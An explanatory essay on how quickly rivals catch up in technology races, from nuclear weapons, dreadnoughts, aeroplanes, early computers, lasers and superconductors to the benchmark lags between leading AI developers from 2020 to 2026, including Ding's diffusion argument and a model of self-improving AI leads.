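American experts knew how to make a bomb, but they disagreed widely about how long the Soviet Union would need to build one. In September 1945, Groves told officials it would take up to ten years. Two months later, he told senators it would take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. In 1948, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer and less accurate estimates.

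In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that another country would need about five years to build an atomic bomb. They considered the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. Only the Soviet Union had a bomb within ten years. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964, and the other three never did. No country has since built its first bomb faster than the United States did, although each country that later built one had evidence that it was possible and far more information about how to do it.

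After 1945, it was public knowledge that an atomic bomb could be built, and part of the method was public too, but new nuclear powers emerged slowly. The United States also did not drive its main rival out of the race. The Soviet Union had little reason to give up, because a second country with the bomb could still deter the first from using it.

### The hydrogen bomb

In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon. The United States thus increased its effort when its lead shrank, as Harris and Vickers's model predicts. Soviet physicists had already begun research on a hydrogen bomb by 1948, partly in response to earlier intelligence about American work. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Soviet Union then built its bomb because it had heard about the American project.

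The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in August 1953, but most of its power still came from fission. The Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Klaus Fuchs, the most important Soviet spy at the American bomb laboratory, had passed on some early ideas. But he left the laboratory in 1946, five years before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that worked, so Soviet physicists had to find a similar one themselves.

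The Soviets had less information about how to build the hydrogen bomb than the fission bomb, yet they caught up with the United States sooner, in three years instead of four. By the 1950s they had experienced weapons scientists and an industry that could make the materials. China went from its first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in three years and overtook France, which took eight, so a lead at one stage did not guarantee a lead at the next.

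### HMS Dreadnought and the contest to build more ships

The battleship HMS Dreadnought, which entered service with the British navy in December 1906, had ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which made it faster. The idea was already public, since an Italian naval designer had published a proposal for a similar ship in 1903. The United States and Japan were also already planning ships with more heavy guns.

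Britain had far more of the older battleships than Germany, but these now mattered much less, so a rival could compete without matching the whole existing fleet. Germany completed its first ship of the new kind in October 1909, nearly three years after Dreadnought. With the basic design known, the contest depended mainly on how many ships each country could pay for and how quickly its shipyards could build them. Britain ordered eight in 1909 after a public scare about German construction. It could outspend Germany on warships, and from 1912 Germany gave priority to its army. When war began in 1914, Britain had about three dreadnoughts for every two German ones.

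Of these weapons, the dreadnought best fits the claim that a known route leads to a contest of speed. The country that was behind eventually eased off, but it kept a large fleet and did not leave the race altogether. Countries that could not have developed dreadnoughts also acquired them by ordering finished ships abroad. Brazil, for example, ordered two from British shipyards, and Argentina and Chile responded with foreign orders of their own. Countries that wanted an atomic bomb could not do the same, because no supplier offered one.

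### Racing against imagined rivals

The number of competitors and their true positions cannot fully explain how hard the United States worked on the atomic bomb. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield argues that the wartime race was partly imaginary. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against a crash programme in 1942. The Americans learned this only late in the war, and they continued at full speed after Germany surrendered because they were still fighting Japan.

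Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, since a peacetime government would have found it hard to justify spending 0.4% of national income on them in a single year. That estimate is speculative, because it depends on what the Soviet Union and Britain would have done without an American bomb. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when German scientists had just discovered fission. The stronger criticism is that the Allies made so little effort to check whether that fear was justified. Ord finds it surprising that they hardly spied on the German programme, even though they repeatedly sabotaged its supply of heavy water.

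The American rush to build missiles after Khrushchev's boasts had a similar cause, since US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of them by 1961 at the latest. Belfield thinks that fear of this imaginary "missile gap" brought the build-up forward by about five years. During the "bomber gap" scare a few years earlier, the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers while overestimating the Soviet long-range force, which had only about 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme because it wrongly believed that the United States had secretly kept its own.

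States also underestimate their rivals, as forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb show. Belfield mentions the Dreadnought programme as a case where intelligence may have been correct. But Britain's large order in 1909 was partly a response to exaggerated fears that Germany was building ships faster than it admitted. In these cases states raced hard because they could not see how far their rivals had got. Even after a weapon's design is published, states still can't tell from it how many a rival is building.

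### How long rivals took to catch up

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to match each other in six technologies. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach another continent, and a MIRV is a missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target. The last column compares the lags with the dates of the events.

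| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's lag | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 | 36 months | 9 months to the 1953 test, 37 to the true hydrogen bomb of 1955 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month | under 1 month to a brief flight into space, 10 to an orbit like the Soviet one |
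| ICBM | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months | the USSR led by 15 months if we count successful tests, not deployment |
| MIRV | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | about five years |

Bostrom's figures are sound for the milestones he chose, except that the lag for the hydrogen bomb does not match the Soviet date in the same table. But it would also be reasonable to use the 1953 test, the first American orbit and the first successful ICBM tests, which would lower the median lag from 20 months to about a year and make the Soviet Union the leader in ICBMs. Bostrom acknowledges that such gaps are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on which achievements we treat as equivalent.

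The table also covers only the first follower. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France 15 years after and China 19 years after. The four-year lag between the two superpowers is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a poorer country could catch up.

Bostrom used these lags to ask whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate all the others, and concluded that this would depend on how quickly AI improved. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition. A small group with a technical lead still does less research than everyone else combined, so larger groups tend to overtake it unless its lead makes it enormously more productive.

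Rivals can sometimes catch up without news of a breakthrough. Bostrom gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers discovered its main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academic researchers found them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. Some of the weapons in the table might also have spread without any leaks, so the lags don't measure how much difference public information made.

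Six cases are also a very small sample, and they are not independent, because they all involve the same two governments, which often used the same scientists, factories and spies from one case to the next. More importantly, a technology can appear in such a table only if at least two countries succeeded. The United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber before cancelling the project in 1961, and no such aircraft entered service. Races towards goals that nobody reached have no dates to compare, so a list of successes makes catching up look more certain than it was at the time.

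## Civilian technology races after a public breakthrough

Many civilian races cost far less to enter than the race for an atomic bomb, so once an inventor shows that something works, universities, companies and even individuals may be able to join in. Money was not the main obstacle in the races to develop the aeroplane, the stored-program computer, the laser and the high-temperature superconductor, and rivals caught up quickly.

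### The aeroplane

Some of Wilbur and Orville Wright's ideas were public before they made their first powered flights in December 1903. The engineer Octave Chanute had described their gliders to an audience in Paris that April. French experimenters built copies from his account, but the copies flew badly because the builders did not understand how the Wrights twisted the wings to balance and turn the aircraft.

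By October 1905 the Wrights could fly 24 miles in 39 minutes. They then stopped flying for two and a half years and refused to show the aircraft to customers who had not signed a contract. Their flights could have shown competitors that such an aircraft was possible, but many Europeans did not believe the reports. The brothers' American patent, granted in 1906, explained their method of control, but few European designers saw its importance.

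Europeans made slower progress on their own. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906, and Henri Farman completed a one-kilometre circuit in January 1908. That August, Wilbur Wright flew in public near Le Mans, banking and turning with a control no European could match. Farman soon fitted his aircraft with ailerons, hinged flaps that do the same job as twisting the wings. That autumn he made flights as long as the Wrights' best of 1905.

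Wilbur Wright flew for two hours and 20 minutes in December 1908. The following August, Henri Farman flew for more than three hours at an air meeting in Reims, where more than 20 aircraft took to the air. Louis Blériot had already flown across the English Channel by then. The Wrights spent much of the next few years suing competitors. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its pilots in France flew mainly European designs.

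Secrecy probably helped the Wrights keep their lead until 1908, since Europeans overtook them within about a year of the public flights. But the Europeans also had good engines and several years of their own experience by then, so they might have caught up soon even without seeing Wilbur fly.

### The stored-program computer

The ENIAC, an electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built for the US Army, was working by the end of 1945. Its operators had to rearrange cables and set switches by hand to give it a new problem. Its designers planned a successor, the EDVAC, that would keep its instructions in the same electronic memory as its data. John von Neumann, a mathematician advising them, described the design in the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* in June 1945. The Moore School distributed 24 copies, and more soon spread around the world, according to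 *EDVAC (Electronic Discrete Variable Automatic Computer)*.

Rivals in this race knew much of the design before anyone had shown that it worked. The ENIAC had shown that large electronic computers could work, but nobody had yet built a stored-program computer. In July and August 1946, the Moore School taught the design in 48 lectures to 28 people from 20 organisations, including Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge. The University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures* notes that Manchester and Cambridge had both decided to build computers by that August, but neither had done any significant design work.

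The new design also needed far fewer vacuum tubes, which made computers cheap enough for groups that could never have afforded to build another ENIAC. The ENIAC needed almost 18,000 tubes, 11,000 of them for a memory that held only 200 digits. Haigh, Priestley and Rope report in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that Cambridge's EDSAC used about 3,000 tubes and the Manchester Mark 1 about 1,300.

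The *First Draft* could not supply a large, reliable memory. The lecturers discussed three candidates: tubes of mercury that stored data as sound waves, a special vacuum tube called the Selectron, and the cathode ray tubes used in radar and television. Haigh and colleagues conclude that a team's success depended largely on whether it could make its memory work. Princeton planned to use the Selectron, while Cambridge chose mercury. Freddie Williams, a radar engineer, turned down an approach from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which had a detailed computer design by Alan Turing but no electronics staff. He concentrated on cathode ray tubes, and his memory became the basis of Manchester's machine.

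Manchester's small experimental computer, the "Baby", ran its first program on 21 June 1948, and the EDSAC followed on 6 May 1949. The EDVAC was not ready until 1951. The science publisher Kronecker Wallis attributes the delay to patent disputes and the loss of key engineers. The EDVAC's chief designers, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, had left in March 1946 after a dispute over patent rights, according to KubeDojo's *The Stored Program*. A court later ruled the EDVAC patent unenforceable because the circulation of the *First Draft* had made the design public too early.

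Whether the British teams came first depends on the definition of a stored program. Haigh and colleagues found that von Neumann's collaborators had converted the ENIAC to the new style of programming by early 1948, and that it ran a complex program before the Baby did. But the converted ENIAC kept its instructions in a memory that the program could not change. If it still counts as a stored-program computer, the Americans were a few months ahead of Manchester. Otherwise, the originators of the design finished about three years behind.

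Publishing the design brought new groups into the race. Because the memory problem was still unsolved, they could beat richer or more experienced teams by backing a different solution.

### The laser

A laser makes excited atoms release their energy in step, which produces a concentrated beam of light. In 1954 Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University built the maser, which does the same with microwaves. Many physicists thought a version for light would need too much power. According to *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988), Townes worked through the equations in September 1957 and realised that visible light would need no more excited atoms than infrared, and would probably be easier to work with.

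In December 1958, Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories published their analysis of how a laser could work. They showed that the power requirement was practical and proposed placing the atoms between two mirrors. Nobody had made a laser yet, but their paper removed much of the doubt about whether one could be built. It did not settle which material to use.

Bromberg, APS's *Hughes Research Laboratories* and Physics World's *And then there was light* together name at least 12 organisations that joined the race. These organisations tried very different materials.

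| Group | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | potassium vapour | failed |
| Bell, led by John Sanders | helium | no laser during his stay of less than a year |
| Hughes | pink ruby | first laser, May 1960 |
| IBM | calcium fluoride containing uranium | worked in November 1960 |
| Bell, led by Ali Javan | helium and neon | first continuous laser, December 1960 |
| American Optical | glass | worked later |

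Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories won the race to build the first laser with pink ruby, a material that others had dismissed. Schawlow had rejected it because its atoms would have to fall back to their lowest energy state, which makes it hard to keep enough of them excited. Irwin Wieder of Westinghouse had estimated that ruby converted only about 1% of the light it absorbed into the required form. Maiman distrusted that figure, measured the efficiency himself and found it was high.

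According to APS, Maiman had $50,000 to spend over nine months. The research company TRG had asked the US Defense Department for $300,000 for its laser project and received $999,000, about 20 times Maiman's budget. Money alone could not guarantee success for the best-funded developer while nobody knew which material would work. This race is good evidence for the claim about contention, but we cannot tell from one race how often a small team would win in these conditions.

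News of rivals also affected how hard the teams worked. At a conference in September 1959, Maiman learned that the other groups were having trouble, and he went home and worked intensely on the project. Two IBM researchers returned from the same meeting and dropped their other work. According to a history published by Optica, Bell encouraged Javan to publish early because its managers feared that the military might classify all laser research.

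Maiman's managers then pressed him to announce his result because they feared that Columbia would beat them. In fact, Columbia's potassium was attacking the seals of its glass tubes and sometimes causing explosions. Abella, who worked on the project as a student, calls it an ultimately failed route in *More light on ruby laser's history* (2010). Hughes held a press conference on 7 July 1960, before Maiman had complete evidence, and some scientists doubted the claim. Like the Americans who raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, Hughes hurried partly because it could not tell how far behind its rival was.

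After Hughes announced the ruby laser, a group at Bell built a near-copy in August and proved beyond doubt that it worked. Wuerker (2010), in *More light on ruby laser's history*, cites this as an example of the rule that skilled people can reproduce an invention once they hear about it. Bell caught up about a month after the announcement, or three months after Maiman's first signs of success.

Some of the other teams kept their own approaches instead of switching to ruby. IBM kept its own material but copied the shape of Maiman's crystal and bought similar flash lamps. Javan's team carried on with gas, which gave a continuous beam where ruby gave only pulses. Bromberg counts five working types of laser by the end of 1960 and at least seven approaches from that period that eventually succeeded. The other approaches were still worth pursuing after ruby worked because different lasers suited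 different uses. In models where exactly one route works, or where only the first success earns anything, these teams would have had much less reason to continue.

### High-temperature superconductors

Before 1986, no known material conducted electricity without resistance above about 23 kelvin (−250°C). That year, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, whose unlikely choice of oxides was an earlier example of a laggard's gamble, reported a ceramic that did so at about 35 kelvin. They described the ingredients, so other laboratories could make the material. But the title of their paper began with "Possible", and few physicists took much notice until a group in Tokyo confirmed the result late that year.

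Within months, American researchers had replaced one of the elements and reached about 90 kelvin, warm enough to use liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant that boils at 77 kelvin. Dosis and Muthoo recount that hundreds of scientists joined the search after the researchers presented their results at a conference in New York in March 1987.

The first discovery proved that a ceramic could superconduct at 35 kelvin and showed other laboratories how to make it. Higher temperatures now seemed like they might be possible, but physicists had no recipe for reaching them and no accepted theory to guide them. Laboratories could cheaply mix and bake new combinations of oxides, so each success encouraged many more attempts. Bednorz and Müller won the 1987 Nobel Prize in Physics, but their material held the temperature record for less than a year.

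### What the four races have in common

| Technology | What became public | What rivals still had to find | Who entered | How soon a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | controlled flight, August 1908 | longer-lasting, faster aircraft | more than 20 aircraft flew at Reims in 1909 | about a year after the public flights |
| Computer | most of the design, 1945–46 | a reliable memory | people from 20 organisations attended the lectures | rivals finished before the EDVAC |
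| Laser | theory and mirror design, 1958 | a suitable material | at least 12 organisations | about a month after the 1960 announcement |
| Superconductor | a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, 1986 | materials for higher temperatures | hundreds of scientists | within months |

In all four cases, public information drew competitors in, and the originators soon lost their technical lead. But many groups could afford to take part in these fields, and we expect less entry where each attempt needs an enormous factory. The cases are also all famous successes, so they leave out announcements that attracted researchers to a dead end, as cold fusion did.

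The laser and the superconductor are the clearest examples of races in which people believed a goal was feasible but did not know how to reach it. Competitors tried many materials, and the winners included people with little money or an unfashionable idea. The aeroplane before 1908 shows that a demonstration has little effect if rivals do not believe it.

Of the technologies discussed here, only the computer is clearly general-purpose. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the think tank EIG (2024) that electric vehicles do not qualify because transport is their only use. The same test would exclude the aeroplane, although economists who define the term more broadly sometimes include it. Lasers are harder to classify because telephone companies, surgeons and manufacturers all use them, but usually as one component of a larger system. High-temperature superconductors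 have so far had only specialised uses, such as powerful magnets and some electricity cables.

### Does it matter who invents a technology first?

Britain's early success with computers did not give it a lasting economic advantage, and American companies came to dominate the industry. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers a reason, arguing that a country gains power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through its own economy (diffusion), and much less by inventing it first.

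Diffusion is slow because other industries have to redesign their work and develop complementary inventions. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that electricity raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo. A rival has time to learn about an invention during that delay, but it cannot as easily catch up in the number of engineers who know how to apply it. According to Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, Ding advises governments to train many competent engineers instead of concentrating on a few top experts.

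Ding supports the argument with three industrial revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarise and debate these cases in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Britain led the first industrial revolution because machinery spread widely through its industries. In the late 19th century, Germany made celebrated discoveries in chemistry, but the United States became more productive by spreading machine tools. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, while American businesses made wider use of computers.

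Ding applied this reasoning to AI in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). It says US security officials are preparing for a sprint to AGI that someone will win within a few years, when they should prepare for a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. If so, a country that reaches AGI second could still come out ahead, so coming second would be valuable enough for it to stay in the race.

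David Kang, another political scientist, questions the historical case, arguing that Japan was unlikely to overtake the United States however it used computers, because its population was so much smaller. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s. This is good evidence that Japan was a serious rival, but it does not show that computers explain why Japan fell back. With only three revolutions to compare, we cannot easily separate the effects of diffusion from those of population, politics and other differences between the countries.

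Daniel Drezner objects that governments cannot use the theory unless they can recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding points to researchers who look for early signs in patents. In China Leadership Monitor, Ding also cites a study of job advertisements which found that machine learning was more likely to qualify as a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

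It is also hard to tell which country is ahead in a long race to spread a technology through the economy. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China's weakness at diffusion left it far from being a science and technology superpower. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also argues that deployment matters most, but says China may already be years ahead because it has deployed AI so quickly in factories, ports and hospitals.

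### When an early lead might last

The most serious challenge to Ding's argument is that AGI may not spread like electricity. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but AGI could do much of the work of adapting businesses to it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this possibility in the debate on Ding's book. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that companies have been slow to adopt AI because it still lacks important abilities. In his view, real AGI would consist of billions of workers that could copy and combine what they learned. A shortage of trained engineers would then hold a country back much less.

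*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines the disagreement with a model of two competing economies. The leader has an initial advantage that lasts between three months and two years. Its rival can then catch up by imitating and investing, but several feedback loops may widen the gap. Better AI may help develop still better AI, wider use may reveal how to improve it, and extra income may pay for more computing hardware.

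Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The two economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times richer than its rival within 20 years. A longer head start made such a gap more likely but had almost no effect on how often the economies converged, which depended on the feedback loops.

These proportions depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not forecasts. One crucial assumption is whether a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks on its own. Sytsma drew the lead's rate of change at random from between −30% and +50% a year, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, should have assumed that it grows. We can therefore estimate the results separately for growing and shrinking leads.

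| Assumption about a lead in AI quality | Approximate number of runs | Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by itself | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Shrinks by itself | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

In the model, an extreme and lasting lead is the usual result when AI can improve itself. Such a lead is rare otherwise, even with the other feedback loops included, which is broadly what Ding would predict. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it, and it leaves out alliances, which a follower might use to catch up.

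Whether AI can improve itself also strongly affects whether the follower can recover after falling behind. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow its construction of hardware once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this policy prevented that gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% with it.

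## How quickly AI developers have caught up with each other's methods

Since 2020 the leading AI companies have published less and less about how they build their models, yet rivals have tended to match each major advance sooner than the one before. Some rivals followed a published method, while others knew little more than that something had worked. Many also trained their models on answers from a rival's model, which can transfer an ability without revealing the method used to develop it.

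### Size becomes a known route

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements of how language models (neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text) improve as they grow. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training cut the error in a model's predictions by about 11%, provided that the developer also increased the data and the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). The pattern was regular enough for a developer to estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

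In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper on GPT-3, gave the model's size, its design and the sources of its training text. Rivals could learn from it that such a model worked and most of how to build one, which left them mainly with the engineering and the cost of the computers.

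Fifteen months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a slightly larger model. Meta gave researchers a model the size of GPT-3 after two years. These dates are only a rough guide to the lag, because matching GPT-3's size did not guarantee matching its quality. Because the method was known and rewarded spending, it attracted new competitors, including Anthropic, which several of the OpenAI researchers behind the 2020 work left to found in 2021. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

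### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. It also published graphs in which scores kept rising as it used more compute for this training or let the model think for longer. But it kept the algorithm and the training problems secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

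Rivals built their own reasoning models without waiting for a published method. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed one on 20 November 2024, Alibaba followed about a week later, and Google released one in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released its full model, R1, with a paper describing the method.

DeepSeek's training starts with an ordinary language model and a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem. The model writes a group of attempts, the program marks them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four of 16 attempts are correct and each earns one point, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are strengthened in proportion to 0.75 and the others weakened in proportion to 0.25. DeepSeek also reported two more elaborate approaches that failed, which saved its rivals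 from trying them.

| Release | What became public | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | size, design, sources of training text | the parameters |
| o1, 2024 | reinforcement learning on written reasoning works, and more compute helps | algorithm, training problems, most of the reasoning |
| R1, 2025 | algorithm, rewards, failed alternatives, the parameters | training data |

R1 is an "open" model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. People can use a "closed" model such as o1 only through its developer's service or a partner's.

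It is debatable whether OpenAI revealed too much when it announced o1. By naming reinforcement learning and showing that more of it kept helping, the company showed rivals where to invest. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares this kind of effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. But DeepSeek was already working in this direction, having published its group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. OpenAI also could not have sold the model without revealing that long written reasoning helped. Epoch AI notes that academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release despite limited public information.

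The followers also used less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much as training o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

### How to calculate a catch-up lag

The simplest way to measure a follower's lag is to count the time between its model's release and a leader's first release of a model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

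GLM-5.2 had a longer lag in other tests, including those run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names the American models that GLM-5.2 most resembled.

| Test | Closest American model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber-security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 months |
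| CAISI, all tasks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6.1 months |

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 model, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time.

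The measured gap depends more on the choice of tests than on the formula. DeepSeek's V4 was about two months behind American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which are private. Private tests make it harder for developers to tune a model to the tests or accidentally train it on the answers.

*How far behind are open models* measures the lag on 17 benchmarks as the time between a closed model first passing a score, such as 60%, and an open model doing so. R1 passed several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Some of that difference may come from how the models were tested, because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions private, and those services can make a model perform slightly worse.

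Progress also comes in jumps, so a developer's lag can look quite different depending on which earlier model we count from. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 therefore came out more than eight months after a slightly worse model and five months after a slightly better one.

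All these figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, which may differ from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index. But from the trend in Moonshot's scores, scaling01 expected the company to need nearly nine months to match Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic had released to selected users in April.

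### Lags in 2025 and 2026

We can use Epoch AI's scores to measure how long other companies took to match GPT-5, counting any score within half a point of GPT-5's as a match.

| Company | Model | Time after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8.0 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 months |
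| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 8.4 months |

The top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, which is too little time to copy it and train a new model, so OpenAI must already have been developing its own. A short lag between leading developers is therefore weak evidence of imitation. The scores are also uncertain by several points, which is often more than the difference between the leaders.

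Comparisons between groups of developers give a range of longer lags.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall | to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
| Open and closed models, overall | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 and American models | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 and American models | July 2026 | 4–5 months | scaling01 |
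| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber-security | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Nearly all the best open models are now Chinese, so comparing open and closed models largely overlaps with comparing China and the United States. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the US frontier since 2023, according to the Epoch AI analysis *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*.

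Analysts disagree about whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). At the start of each era, a leading company jumps ahead, and then others work out what it did. In each era, open models have matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

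A follower can catch up with a new method faster than before even as its usual lag grows. For example, it might match the first model of an era after six months instead of 12, but then take nine months, longer than before, to match each of the leader's improvements.

A follower can appear to catch up and then fall behind again within months. Artificial Analysis ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents it as a sign of how quickly such a lead can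 shrink.

American models still led in cyber-security, though. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

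### Two companies speed up at different times

scaling01 identifies one clear break in the trend of AI progress, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and a more doubtful one in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and agents became much more useful. OpenAI led the first change and Anthropic the second, which suggests that each company sped up once, at a different time. Epoch AI's scores give a less tidy picture.

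| Company | Models compared | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (November 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o3 (April 2025) | 44 |
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 18 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 21 |

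OpenAI made one large jump in capabilities, when it moved to reasoning models with o1. Anthropic made a similar jump about five months later with its own first reasoning model, then sped up again in late 2025. Anthropic's first jump looks like a new method spreading from one company to another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links faster progress to reasoning models, on three of its four measures.

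One possible explanation for Anthropic's later acceleration is that it found a better way to train agents, which rivals would probably copy eventually. Another is that it gained more than rivals from using its own AI for research, an advantage that would be harder to copy. *My picture of the present in AI* supports this second explanation only weakly. It suggests that Anthropic's internal models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do, but that a 1.6-fold gain in engineering speed makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 times faster.

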